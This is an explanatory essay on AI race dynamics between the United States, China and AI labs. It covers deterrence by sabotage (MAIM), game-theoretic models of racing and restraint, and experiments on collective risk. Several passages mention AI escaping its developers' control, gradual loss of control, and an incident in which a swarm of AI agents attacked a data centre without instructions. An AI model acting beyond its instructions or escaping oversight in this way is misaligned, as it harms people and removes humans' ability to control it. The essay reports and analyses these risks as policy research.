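Amodei also answers that Chinese projects would run the risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". Shultz objects that Amodei gives no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that China's standards agency, working with its internet regulator, has warned that AI may go beyond human control. Shultz also points out that OpenAI had just disclosed six more cases of worrying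 behaviour by its models. Amodei's main example of dangerous behaviour also comes from an American company, and he acknowledges similar, milder incidents at his own.

Finally, the owners of the winning system could seize power at home. This danger is greater if, as the racers assume, the system gives its owners a decisive advantage over foreign armies, because they would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens. Katzke and Futerman add that a racing country would have to build the system quickly and secretly, leaving the public little chance to object.

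Katzke and Futerman quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who hopes that the American constitution would keep such power in check. Supporters of racing can also argue that a Chinese victory would be worse for freedom than an American one. Katzke and Futerman agree that a democratic America would be the better winner, but doubt it would stay democratic, because a constitution restrains people only while nobody is strong enough to ignore it. An alliance might do better than one country if several governments had to approve every use of the system, but that would be a form of cooperation and would weaken the case for acting alone.

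### Is racing still the lesser risk?

A government may race to build superintelligence even if it thinks racing is dangerous, as long as it thinks holding back is more dangerous. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it expects to end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. It considers those outcomes equally bad, so it takes the 10% risk and builds.

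The other two barriers can reverse that decision. Suppose building also brings a 10% chance of war and a 5% chance of tyranny at home, and the government considers these just as bad. The chance of avoiding all three disasters is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 77%, so the risk of building is about 23% and the government should hold back. If the chance of war were 5% instead, the risk would be about 19%, and the government should build. The decision therefore depends heavily on probabilities that nobody knows.

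The 20% can also change with what the United States does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes rivals more likely to race, while cooperation and perhaps carefully designed deterrence make them less so. They accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but find such certainty implausible. (Both papers deny that racing is the best policy whatever the other side does, a claim that belongs with the models of races in the next section.)

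They also question whether AGI would give its first owner complete dominance. If it doesn't, losing the race is less frightening, and rivals have less reason to start a war over it. But then the winner can't protect everybody, because it can't stop a determined great power from building its own dangerous system. The plan therefore requires a decisive advantage, which is also what makes the barriers so high.

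Winning the AI race once would not be enough for existential security. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the risks can return with each new system, long after the first AGI. Among these risks, they include a gradual loss of control, in which AI does what its owners intend, but competition leads people to hand over more and more decisions until they no longer control their own institutions. The winner would have to avoid all these risks indefinitely.

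### Stopping rivals by threat

A country that can't trust its rivals or be sure of beating them could try to stop them. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and technology executive Alexandr Wang propose a strategy based on this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

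On this reasoning, a government that sees a rival approaching superintelligence would rather sabotage the project than wait, because it expects either to fall under the rival's control or to suffer when the rival loses control of its system. It can start covertly, using spies to tamper with a model's training or hackers to damage a data centre. If that fails, it can attack openly and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Since every major power can do this to the others, none can expect a bid for dominance to succeed, so none should try. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the great powers are already in roughly this position.

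For the threat to work, each side must know where the other's large data centres are and notice when a project becomes dangerous. It must also make clear what would provoke an attack, so that the other side can continue with ordinary AI work. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, therefore recommends that governments explain the steps by which they would escalate and accept more transparency. It also recommends building data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people.

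MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in its timing. A nuclear power can wait until somebody attacks it and then retaliate from its submarines. Under MAIM, a government must attack first, before the rival finishes. If it waits too long, it may have no means of responding, so a false alarm is much more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include preventive war among the catastrophic risks of AI, citing the strategy paper itself.

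Signs of dangerous progress are also hard to read. Katzke and Futerman's argument about secrecy supports MAIM up to a point, since a huge project is difficult to hide. But rivals can't use satellite counts of buildings or measurements of heat to tell how capable the software inside has become. If AI systems are improving their successors, a project could become dangerous without any change visible from outside.

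Sabotage may not have a lasting effect either. Engineers would still have their knowledge after bombs destroyed their chips, and copies of a model may survive elsewhere. The attacker might have to strike repeatedly, risking a wider war each time. The incident that alarmed Amodei raises another problem. If a swarm of American agents attacked a Chinese data centre without instructions, Beijing could easily mistake it for the first stage of sabotage.

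Whether MAIM counts as cooperation depends on how governments practise it. If each side holds back only because it fears an attack, they have not agreed to anything, and either will go ahead as soon as it thinks it can do so without being attacked. But to keep the threats stable, both have to cooperate in practice, even if they don't call it that, by recognising the same limits, leaving ordinary data centres alone, keeping their AI projects visible to each other and answering the telephone when something goes wrong. The United States and the Soviet Union went further in 1990 and made their shared interest explicit in a joint statement that favoured weapons able to survive a first strike. MAIM also needs at least two powers that can hurt each other, so even if it works, it supports the view that a few major powers would be enough. In a one-country version, the United States would threaten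 everybody else while it continued to build AI itself.

### What one country would need

If the leading country stopped alone, that would be enough only if researchers solved the safety problem before rivals caught up and every later developer used the solution. The 2026 evidence is against this. Anthropic says that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power but that Chinese laboratories are "not far behind" in model quality. Even ChinaTalk's larger estimate of the lead barely reaches the lower end of the year or two that Amodei wants, and Lifland wants far longer. A slowdown of some months looks feasible, but nobody cited here expects that to be enough.

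The winner of a race would first have to use its lead to work on safety. Amodei would do this, but he doesn't govern the United States, and *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump has opposed slowing down. The winner's rivals would also have to let it finish. Under Amodei's plan, Washington would also keep chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry has attacked the plan. China Daily, a state newspaper, called it an attempt "to blunt China's AI advance". These reactions show deep suspicion, but they aren't evidence that Chinese leaders expect superintelligence to bring decisive military power, so an attack on American data centres may be unlikely for now. It would become more likely if they came to expect this, as the racers do.

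Even Amodei doesn't propose that America act entirely alone. The last step of his plan is to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible, and in his November essay he again called for working with China on safety alongside export controls. But Lifland reads that essay as relying mostly on a domestic slowdown. Amodei still rejects a halt, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

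A country that relied on threats would have to detect every dangerous project, stop it without starting a major war, and keep doing so for as long as the technology existed. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and still did not prevent the Soviet Union from building its own. China could already answer an attack with nuclear weapons. American threats would be more credible against a small state without nuclear weapons, at least while a dangerous project needs a data centre too large to hide.

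## What do models of races say about the number of racers?

In what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, a government races because racing is best for it whatever its rival does, so a rival's promise of restraint changes nothing. In a trust dilemma, a government races only because it expects its rival to race, so such a promise could end the race. The difference matters even more when there are more than two racers.

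### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose between holding back and racing. The numbers below show how much each outcome is worth to them, with A's payoff first. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state does best by racing alone:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and only 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and B can make the same calculation, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

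In a trust dilemma, the two highest payoffs change places:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A wants to hold back if B does, and to race if B races. Joint restraint and a mutual race are both stable outcomes (Nash equilibria), because neither state can gain by changing course alone. Both states prefer joint restraint and would race only out of mistrust.

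Which table fits AI depends on what would happen to a state that built superintelligence while nobody else was trying to. If the state could control the system and use it to dominate its rivals, it might do better than under joint restraint, as in the first table. If the system would probably escape the state's control or provoke a war, the state would do worse, as in the second.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, assumes that one of two countries is certain to develop AGI. Each country chooses between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Both tend to accelerate if the advantage of being first is greater than the perceived risk of accelerating. If the perceived risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes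 more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also for RAND, adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and proliferation, and concludes that they could create the conditions for cooperation.

Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is a trust dilemma because even a state that raced alone would face three barriers to winning: war, loss of control and tyranny at home. These could deter even a government that cared only about its own survival. In their illustrative payoffs, joint restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1, and holding back while the other races 0. (Read in the usual way, their table swaps the 2 and the 0, but only the order given here fits their argument.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. They conclude that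 even far from perfect inspections could sustain an agreement. However, this depends on joint restraint being worth much more than racing alone, and a government that expected to control its system easily would put a much higher value on racing alone.

In a 2023 article for Time magazine, the AI researcher Katja Grace explains why racing can be the losing move. In an ordinary arms race, one side can hope to win, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. She compares the AI race to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person considers sprinting because he thinks he would be more careful than Bob, who might sprint anyway, but if the ice breaks, everybody falls in. Grace adds that researchers and investors who want fame and fortune may care far more than the public about which company wins. Two countries could therefore face a trust dilemma while the companies inside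 them face a prisoner's dilemma.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint, show how one kind of dilemma turns into the other. Two states each either pause or race. The pause is temporary, so somebody eventually builds superintelligence, but safely. If a racing state wins, it causes a catastrophe with probability 15%, a figure that they base on surveys of experts. Let C be how bad that catastrophe would be, with the value of winning safely set at 1. Let W be the winner's advantage (1 if the winner takes all), σ the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, s = 0.85 the safety level of a racer, b = (1 − s)/σ the boost from racing, and q the state's chance of losing when both states do the same thing. A state should then pause

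- if its rival pauses and C ≥ W(1 − e⁻ᵇ)q/(1 − s) − 1
- if its rival races and C ≥ sW(eᵇ − 1)q/(1 − s) − 1

For two evenly matched states with a winner's advantage of W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the thresholds for C are about 1.6 and 8.9. If both governments put C below 1.6, each races whatever the other does. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a trust dilemma, and above 8.9 each would pause even if the other raced. Restraint is easier when the winner's advantage is smaller. With W = 0.7, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

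Human extinction is surely more than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, so on these numbers a well-informed government would at least be in a trust dilemma. But governments act on what they believe, and some may think 15% is far too high.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern in a different model. Two firms can change their speed at any time, while safety research advances steadily. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits permanently. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind they study. When it is high, pacing themselves is the only one, and at levels in between, the firms may do either. A reassuring discovery about AI safety could therefore start a race that fear of disaster had prevented. Fudenberg and Koh think the results may also apply to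 the United States and China.

### From two states to eight

Trust becomes harder to maintain as the number of states grows. In the trust dilemma above, a state gets 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back while the other races. If it thinks the other will hold back with probability p, its average payoff is 4p from holding back and 3p + (1 − p) from racing. Holding back is better if 4p > 2p + 1, or p > 1/2.

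Now suppose there are n states, and one state will face a race if any of the other n − 1 races. If each of the others independently holds back with probability 0.9, the chance that they all do is 0.9ⁿ⁻¹.

| Number of states | Chance that all the others hold back | Average payoff from holding back | Average payoff from racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 3.60 | 2.80 |
| 4 | 73% | 2.92 | 2.46 |
| 7 | 53% | 2.13 | 2.06 |
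| 8 | 48% | 1.91 | 1.96 |
| 20 | 14% | 0.54 | 1.27 |

If each state is 90% likely to hold back, restraint is the better choice for a state when there are up to seven states, but not when there are eight. The 90% would then fall, because the other seven states can make the same calculation and would also have reason to race. With 190 states, each would have to be about 99.6% likely to hold back for restraint to remain the better choice.

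The limit can shift a lot if the example's assumptions change. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, restraint is worthwhile with up to 21 states, because joint restraint is worth so much more than a race. If the world can tolerate one racer and trouble starts only with the second, the limit is 17 with the original payoffs. States that couldn't build superintelligence don't count toward the limit.

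The example also treats the states' decisions as independent. If the smaller powers all copied the United States and China, the chance that they all held back would hardly fall as their number grew. The states also decide only once, without seeing what the others are doing. If they could detect cheating early, they would lose less by trusting the others at first.

### *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) has the best-known model with any number of racers. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability s, where s is the winner's safety level, and causes a disaster with probability 1 −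 s, whatever precautions the other teams took.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. A team that abandons all its precautions gains one point. If capabilities range from 0 to 10, that point rarely decides the race, but if they range from 0 to 0.5, it nearly always does.

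Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth se to it, because the winner's AI works with probability s and the team values its own success e more than a rival's. But its AI is now more dangerous by ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so

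s = μ/(en)

and the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. Adding teams makes each one less careful, because it becomes less likely that its own carelessness will ever matter.

Enmity and the number of teams enter this formula only as a product, so halving the enmity among ten teams would reduce the risk exactly as much as five of them dropping out. This supports improving relations between the racers rather than reducing their number, at least when nobody knows who is ahead.

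If each team knows its own capability but not the others', the weak teams take the most risk. A team with capability x chooses s = x/k, where k = en − e + 1, or complete safety if x is at least k. The risk of disaster is

- 1 − nμ/((n + 1)k) if μ is less than k
- kⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) otherwise

If every team knows every capability, the strongest team always wins. Its safety depends on its lead Δ over the second-best team: it chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is at least e. With that much safety, it isn't worthwhile for the second team to cut corners to overtake it. The risk is

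- 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ is less than e
- 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) otherwise

With μ = 4 and maximum enmity (e = 1), the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Number of teams | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 10 | 60% | 64% | 65% |

The risk usually rises with the number of teams and with how much they know, and it is always lowest when none of them knows anything.

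When capability matters a lot and teams know only their own, adding teams can make the race safer. With μ = 10 and e = 1, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. But more competition also makes every team less careful, and with ten teams the risk rises to 9%.

The other exception is that, if enmity is low and skill matters little, the race can be safer when teams know every team's capability than when they know only their own. For two teams with e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is 42% when both capabilities are known and 56% when each team knows only its own.

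The percentages aren't forecasts, since nobody knows μ or e for the real AI race. In the model, teams also choose their level of safety only once and can't negotiate, and the race ends when one of them builds the first AI. The model is useful mainly for showing that sensible racers can accept a very high risk of disaster, and for showing how the number of racers adds to that risk.

### Does it help to know where rivals stand?

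In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

eᵐᵏ¹/(eᵐᵏ¹ + eᵐᵏ²)

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. At m = 0 the winner is a matter of chance, and at a very high m even a tiny advantage is enough. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because it pays more to cut corners. This fits the early history of the atomic bomb. While nobody knew whether it would work, American, German and Soviet physicists published important results on nuclear fission. American scientists began to conceal theirs around 1940, when success seemed closer.

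Luck also affects whether it is safer for states to know each other's capability. States compete less if they learn that they are far apart in capability, but cut corners if they learn that they are close. The second effect is stronger only in very decisive races (in one of the paper's examples, when m is above about 6), so in other races it is safer if both states know each other's capability than if each knows only its own. Secrecy can also mislead a state that is really ahead. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of intercontinental missiles, and American planners, believing they were far behind, hurried to build their own. When the United States discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

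Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder. If firms can hide new capabilities for a while before using them, a firm that breaks an agreement can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The apparent conflict with *Racing to the Precipice* arises because teams in that model choose their safety only once, so they can use information about a rival's position only to decide how much risk to take. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and respond. Their model is closer to the situation of governments negotiating a pact, because each government would want to know whether the other was still keeping its promise.

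### States that are behind

Outsiders to a pact between the leading powers would be behind them, at least at first. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the trailing state can be the harder one to restrain. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1 as before. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, but the rival races because racing, though risky, is its only real chance of winning.

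In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that whether a weaker state cuts corners on safety depends on enmity and on how far behind it is. In their model, states learn more about a technology over time and can wait until they know how to use it safely. If enmity is moderate, or the weaker state isn't very capable, it doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. If enmity is high and the weaker state is closer to the leader, it cuts corners. By this account, a hostile outsider within reach of the leaders would be the most dangerous kind, and a weak and fairly friendly one would pose little danger.

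A leader can therefore try to give its rival a reason to wait. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the weaker state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can be self-enforcing, but when the rewards for leading are high, it works only if the gap between the two states is neither too large nor too small. The leader makes a different concession under the pacing strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model. It eventually waits, while the firm that is behind keeps developing at full speed until it catches up. An American government that wanted to keep its lead would find that hard to accept.

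### More competitors

Most of these later models have only two racers, so they can't show how many racers would be too many. Roussel and colleagues expect that more racers would leave less room for a moratorium, but they don't model this effect. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also models two racers, but acknowledges that companies and smaller states may be in the real race too.

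*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) varies the number of racers, but the racers are companies, not countries. Each company decides how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable during a "takeoff", the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Going faster gives a company a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but also raises the chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out every company's value.

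A lab slows down only if another month of delay reduces the danger by enough. Let N be the number of labs, r the monthly discount rate, π the prize's share of the industry's value and κ how strongly the prize depends on arriving early. Under a common rule, the labs accept a month of delay if it reduces the total hazard by at least r. A lab that races requires

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The first term grows with N because each lab counts only its own share of the harm, and the second grows because each lab has more rivals to beat. In Gan's example, the common rule requires a 0.25% reduction for each month, whereas racing labs require 5.0% when there are two labs, 8.3% when there are three and 10.6% when there are four.

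In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. If three labs follow a common rule, the probability is 6%, and the takeoff lasts 69 months instead of 18. The 75% is an input Gan borrowed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so none of these figures are estimates of the real danger. The calculation also assumes that adding a lab doesn't increase the total hazard at a given speed. If each extra lab brings its own hazard, individual labs may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five labs.

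More competitors can also make it more tempting to skip safety precautions. *To regulate or not* (Han and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which teams choose each round whether to take precautions. The teams share the market's profits in proportion to their speed, and a team that skips precautions risks being discovered and earning nothing. Suppose that skipping precautions doubles a team's speed and only one team does it. In a race between two teams, its share rises from one half to two thirds, and a 25% chance of discovery is enough to cancel the gain. With five teams, its share rises from one fifth to one third, so the chance of discovery has to be 40%. These figures ignore the danger of disaster, which would give every team another reason to take precautions. Abraham and colleagues cite later work by Han's group on how rewards and punishments between competitors can promote cooperation.

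### Why agreements that enforce themselves stay small

No world government can force states to keep a treaty, so each member must be better off staying in than leaving. The economist Scott Barrett, whose types of public goods appeared earlier, studied such self-enforcing agreements in the 1990s, mainly with environmental treaties in mind. He found that when the gains from cooperation are large, these agreements tend to have few members.

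A simple version of the argument has 100 identical countries. A country that restrains itself gives up 10, and every country, itself included, gains 4. No country would do this alone. If all 100 did it, each would gain a net 400 − 10 = 390.

A treaty with three members can be self-enforcing. Each member's restraint gives the three a combined gain of 12, more than the 10 that member loses by holding back, so they all hold back and each ends up with 12 − 10 = 2. If one left, the other two would gain only 8 from each act of restraint and would stop holding back, so the one that left would get nothing. But a fourth country has no reason to join, because it gets 12 as an outsider without holding back and would get only 16 − 10 = 6 as a member. The treaty therefore stops at three members and achieves only 3% of the possible gain.

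If each country's restraint benefits every country by only 0.11, a self-enforcing treaty has 91 members. With fewer members, each would lose more from restraint than it gained. The treaty achieves 91% of the possible gain, but even complete cooperation would give each country a gain of only 1. Self-enforcing treaties therefore have fewer members when countries have more to gain from cooperating.

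This result counts against a near-universal AI treaty if outsiders can enjoy the safety that others provide while profiting from their own dangerous AI. A free-rider then does better than the members, as in a prisoner's dilemma. But in a trust dilemma where a single racer endangers everybody, a country that leaves the treaty destroys its own safety too. The treaty can then be self-enforcing with any number of members, as long as it includes every racer and they trust each other. It achieves very little if even one racer is left out, but if only three countries could build superintelligence, only those three would need to join.

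### A pact among some of the racers

In Gan's model, each lab adds its own part of the danger, so the risk falls partway if only some labs slow down. By his formula, if one of three labs slowed to the pace of the common rule and the other two kept their speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 61%. If two labs slowed down, it would fall to about 40%, still far above the 6% when all three do.

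The other labs would probably respond, however. When one of N labs slows slightly, the rest also slow if the prize for winning is more than N(N − 2) times what a lab is worth without it, and speed up if it is less. This threshold is zero with two labs, 3 with three and 15 with five. A lab that slows down is therefore most likely to slow the others if it has only one rival, who will always slow a little in response. Gan finds that if one of three labs slows all the way to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals also slow, but only part of the way. A voluntary promise by all three to slow down would not hold, since each would gain by speeding up again.

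In *Racing to the Precipice*, only the winner's safety matters, so it makes a great difference whether the members of a pact merge or stop. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams, but they don't calculate what would happen if the two strongest did it. Their rule for the case where teams know every capability makes this possible. If the merged team keeps the capability of its stronger half, its safety depends on its lead over the third team instead of the second. If the two leaders halt instead and nobody follows them, the third team becomes the leader and the fourth its closest rival. With μ = 4 and e = 1, the risks of disaster are:

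| Number of teams at the start | No pact | The leading two merge | The leading two halt and the rest race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 14% | 45% |
| 10 | 65% | 36% | 65% |

Merging works well because the new team has a longer lead, which gives it time to be careful. Halting doesn't reduce the risk at all, because the third and fourth teams are, on average, as close together as the first and second were.

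The figures overstate the benefits of a joint project because they are based on the assumptions that its two halves trust each other completely and that careful developers never make mistakes. They also understate the benefits of a halt. The model doesn't include time, so it leaves out any progress safety researchers might make while the third team catches up. It also spreads the teams evenly, whereas the United States and China may be far ahead of everybody else. The longer the third team needs to catch up, the more safety research a halt allows, and the more time the leaders have to persuade that team to stop too.

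## Do people, companies and governments race as the models predict?

People, companies and governments behave partly as the models predict. In laboratory games, people usually hold back together if they know exactly how much restraint will prevent a disaster, and nearly always fail if they don't know. In war games about AI, players mostly race, and those who sign agreements often cheat. In 2026, real AI companies were somewhat more cautious than these players, and it isn't clear that China is racing towards superintelligence.

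### Groups facing a shared disaster

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) tested whether groups would pay to avoid a loss that would hurt every member. Each student in a group of six started with €40 and, in each of ten rounds, could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120 by the end, an average of €20 each, the students kept whatever they had left. If it didn't, they lost all of it with a probability they knew in advance.

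When that probability was 90%, five of ten groups reached the target. At 50%, one of ten did, and at 10%, none did. The 10% result is reasonable, since a student who paid nothing would keep €36 on average, against €20 for one who paid a full share. The 90% result is more worrying, because half the groups still missed the target, most of them narrowly, even though a student in a group where nobody paid would keep only €4 on average. Everybody wanted the group to succeed, but each student could hope that the others would make up the shortfall.

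The students could see each other's payments but couldn't discuss them. Governments can talk, so Barrett and Dannenberg added a round of negotiation in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). They put 400 students in Magdeburg into 40 groups of ten. Each player could buy ten chips at 10 cents each and another ten at €1 each, and contribute them to the group. Every contributed chip paid each of the ten players 5 cents. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Before buying anything, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

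In some games the players didn't know how large the loss would be, and in others they didn't know how many chips they needed. A spinning wheel determined the unknown amount after they had contributed.

| What the players didn't know | Groups that avoided disaster | Average number of chips contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| The loss (€10 to €20) | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| The threshold (100 to 200 chips) | 0 of 10 | 77 |
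| Both | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm, but uncertainty about the threshold did severe harm. To see why, suppose the threshold is known to be 150 chips and nine players contribute 15 each. If the tenth gives nothing, she saves €6 but triggers the disaster and loses more than €15. So she wants to contribute as long as the others do, as in a trust dilemma.

Now suppose that the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 and that the other nine players contribute all 20 of their chips. If the tenth player keeps her ten expensive chips, she saves €10. The total falls from 200 to 190, which raises the chance of disaster from zero to 10%. That costs her €1.50 on average, and she loses another 50 cents because there are fewer chips, so she is better off keeping them. But if all ten players keep their expensive chips, the total is 100 and disaster is certain,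 so the unknown threshold has turned the trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma.

It also changed what the players proposed and whether they kept their pledges. When they knew the threshold, 98% contributed at least as much as they had pledged. When they didn't, they proposed higher targets than before, made pledges to get others to contribute, and then mostly broke those pledges.

### How much uncertainty is too much?

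Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, looked for the point at which cooperation breaks down. Let X be each player's loss in a disaster, c the cost of an expensive chip and b what every chip pays each player. If everybody else does their part, a player is better off contributing as long as the range of possible thresholds is no wider than

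X/(c − b)

With the numbers in the experiment, this is 15/(1 − 0.05), or about 15.8 chips, so cooperation should be possible when the threshold could be anywhere from 145 to 155, but not when it could be anywhere from 140 to 160.

| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who contributed at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
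| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The first and last rows match the 2012 results and are probably the same games. In the second row, the six groups that weren't certain to avoid disaster still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. In the third row, every group ended in disaster, although the players knew the threshold to within about 7%.

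Nobody knows the threshold for AI to within 7%, or anything close to it. A treaty might limit how much training compute a developer may use, but no scientist can say that models become unsafe at exactly that limit. A government that wants to go a little further can always argue that doing so will probably be harmless. If every government reasons like this, they may end up going much further than any of them thinks wise.

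The players knew that every threshold in the range was equally likely, but AI experts don't even agree on how likely each threshold is. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* describes an experiment in which groups did particularly badly when they knew neither the threshold nor the odds of each possible value. Groups did better if members showed early that they were willing to contribute and share the burden fairly.

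However, the formula also gives some hope, because the tolerable range grows with the loss. If a disaster had cost each player €95 instead of €15, contributing would have been worthwhile even with a threshold anywhere between 100 and 200. Human extinction is an enormous loss, so governments that took it seriously could hold back despite not knowing where the danger begins. But some officials may think that the loss from superintelligence is zero, whereas the loss in these games was never below €10. Those officials are closer to the students who faced a 10% risk, among whom no group reached its target.

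*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which reviews these experiments, reports that people contribute more when they face an uncertain threshold than when there is no threshold. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, players got better results when they could tell each other how they felt about the game and its prospects. The messages had no effect on committed free-riders, but they kept the more generous players from giving up when the group fell behind.

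These results also bear on how many countries a pact can include. In the games with a known threshold and a known loss, both failures happened because a single player contributed far less than they had pledged. Two of the 200 players in all the games with a known threshold did this. If each member of a pact had the same 1% chance of ruining it, a pact of two would fail 2% of the time, a pact of ten about 10% and a pact of 190 about 85%. In an AI pact, only the countries that can build dangerous systems would add to this risk, and inspectors might catch some violators in time.

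Governments, unlike students playing for about €20, act for other people, which can change how they behave. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016), groups elected representatives to play a similar game for them. Voters favoured selfish players, who held back their own money and left fairer representatives to make up most of the difference. An elected leader who leaves restraint to other countries may therefore be doing what voters want.

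### An experiment on the AI race

In all these games, players tried to avoid a loss and could not win anything by getting ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) added a race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired up participants and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, a player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Players who won or tied risked a setback, which was more likely the more often they had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

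Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that a higher maximum risk would make players more careful. But a maximum of 90% made no significant difference compared with 60%, and many players still took risks. The researchers also could not predict a player's choices from a separate test of willingness to take risks.

They then looked for other patterns. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. In the fullest versions of the analysis, this raised the odds by roughly 80 to 90% in the baseline case. Players who started out unsafe also tended to stay that way. The effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind took more risks than players who were ahead, but the result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses, and barely so there. Because the researchers looked for these patterns after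 their predictions had failed, somebody should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on them.

If the patterns hold, they fit a trust dilemma better than a prisoner's dilemma, since players in a prisoner's dilemma have no reason to care what their opponent did last time unless they hope to influence what happens next. They also suggest that a government could start a race because it wrongly concluded that its rival was cutting corners. But the experiment leaves out the main reason for restraint, which is that a superintelligence that escaped its developer's control could kill the loser of the race along with the winner. In the experiment, a setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk. Each race also had only two players, so the results don't show what a third would do.

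### War games

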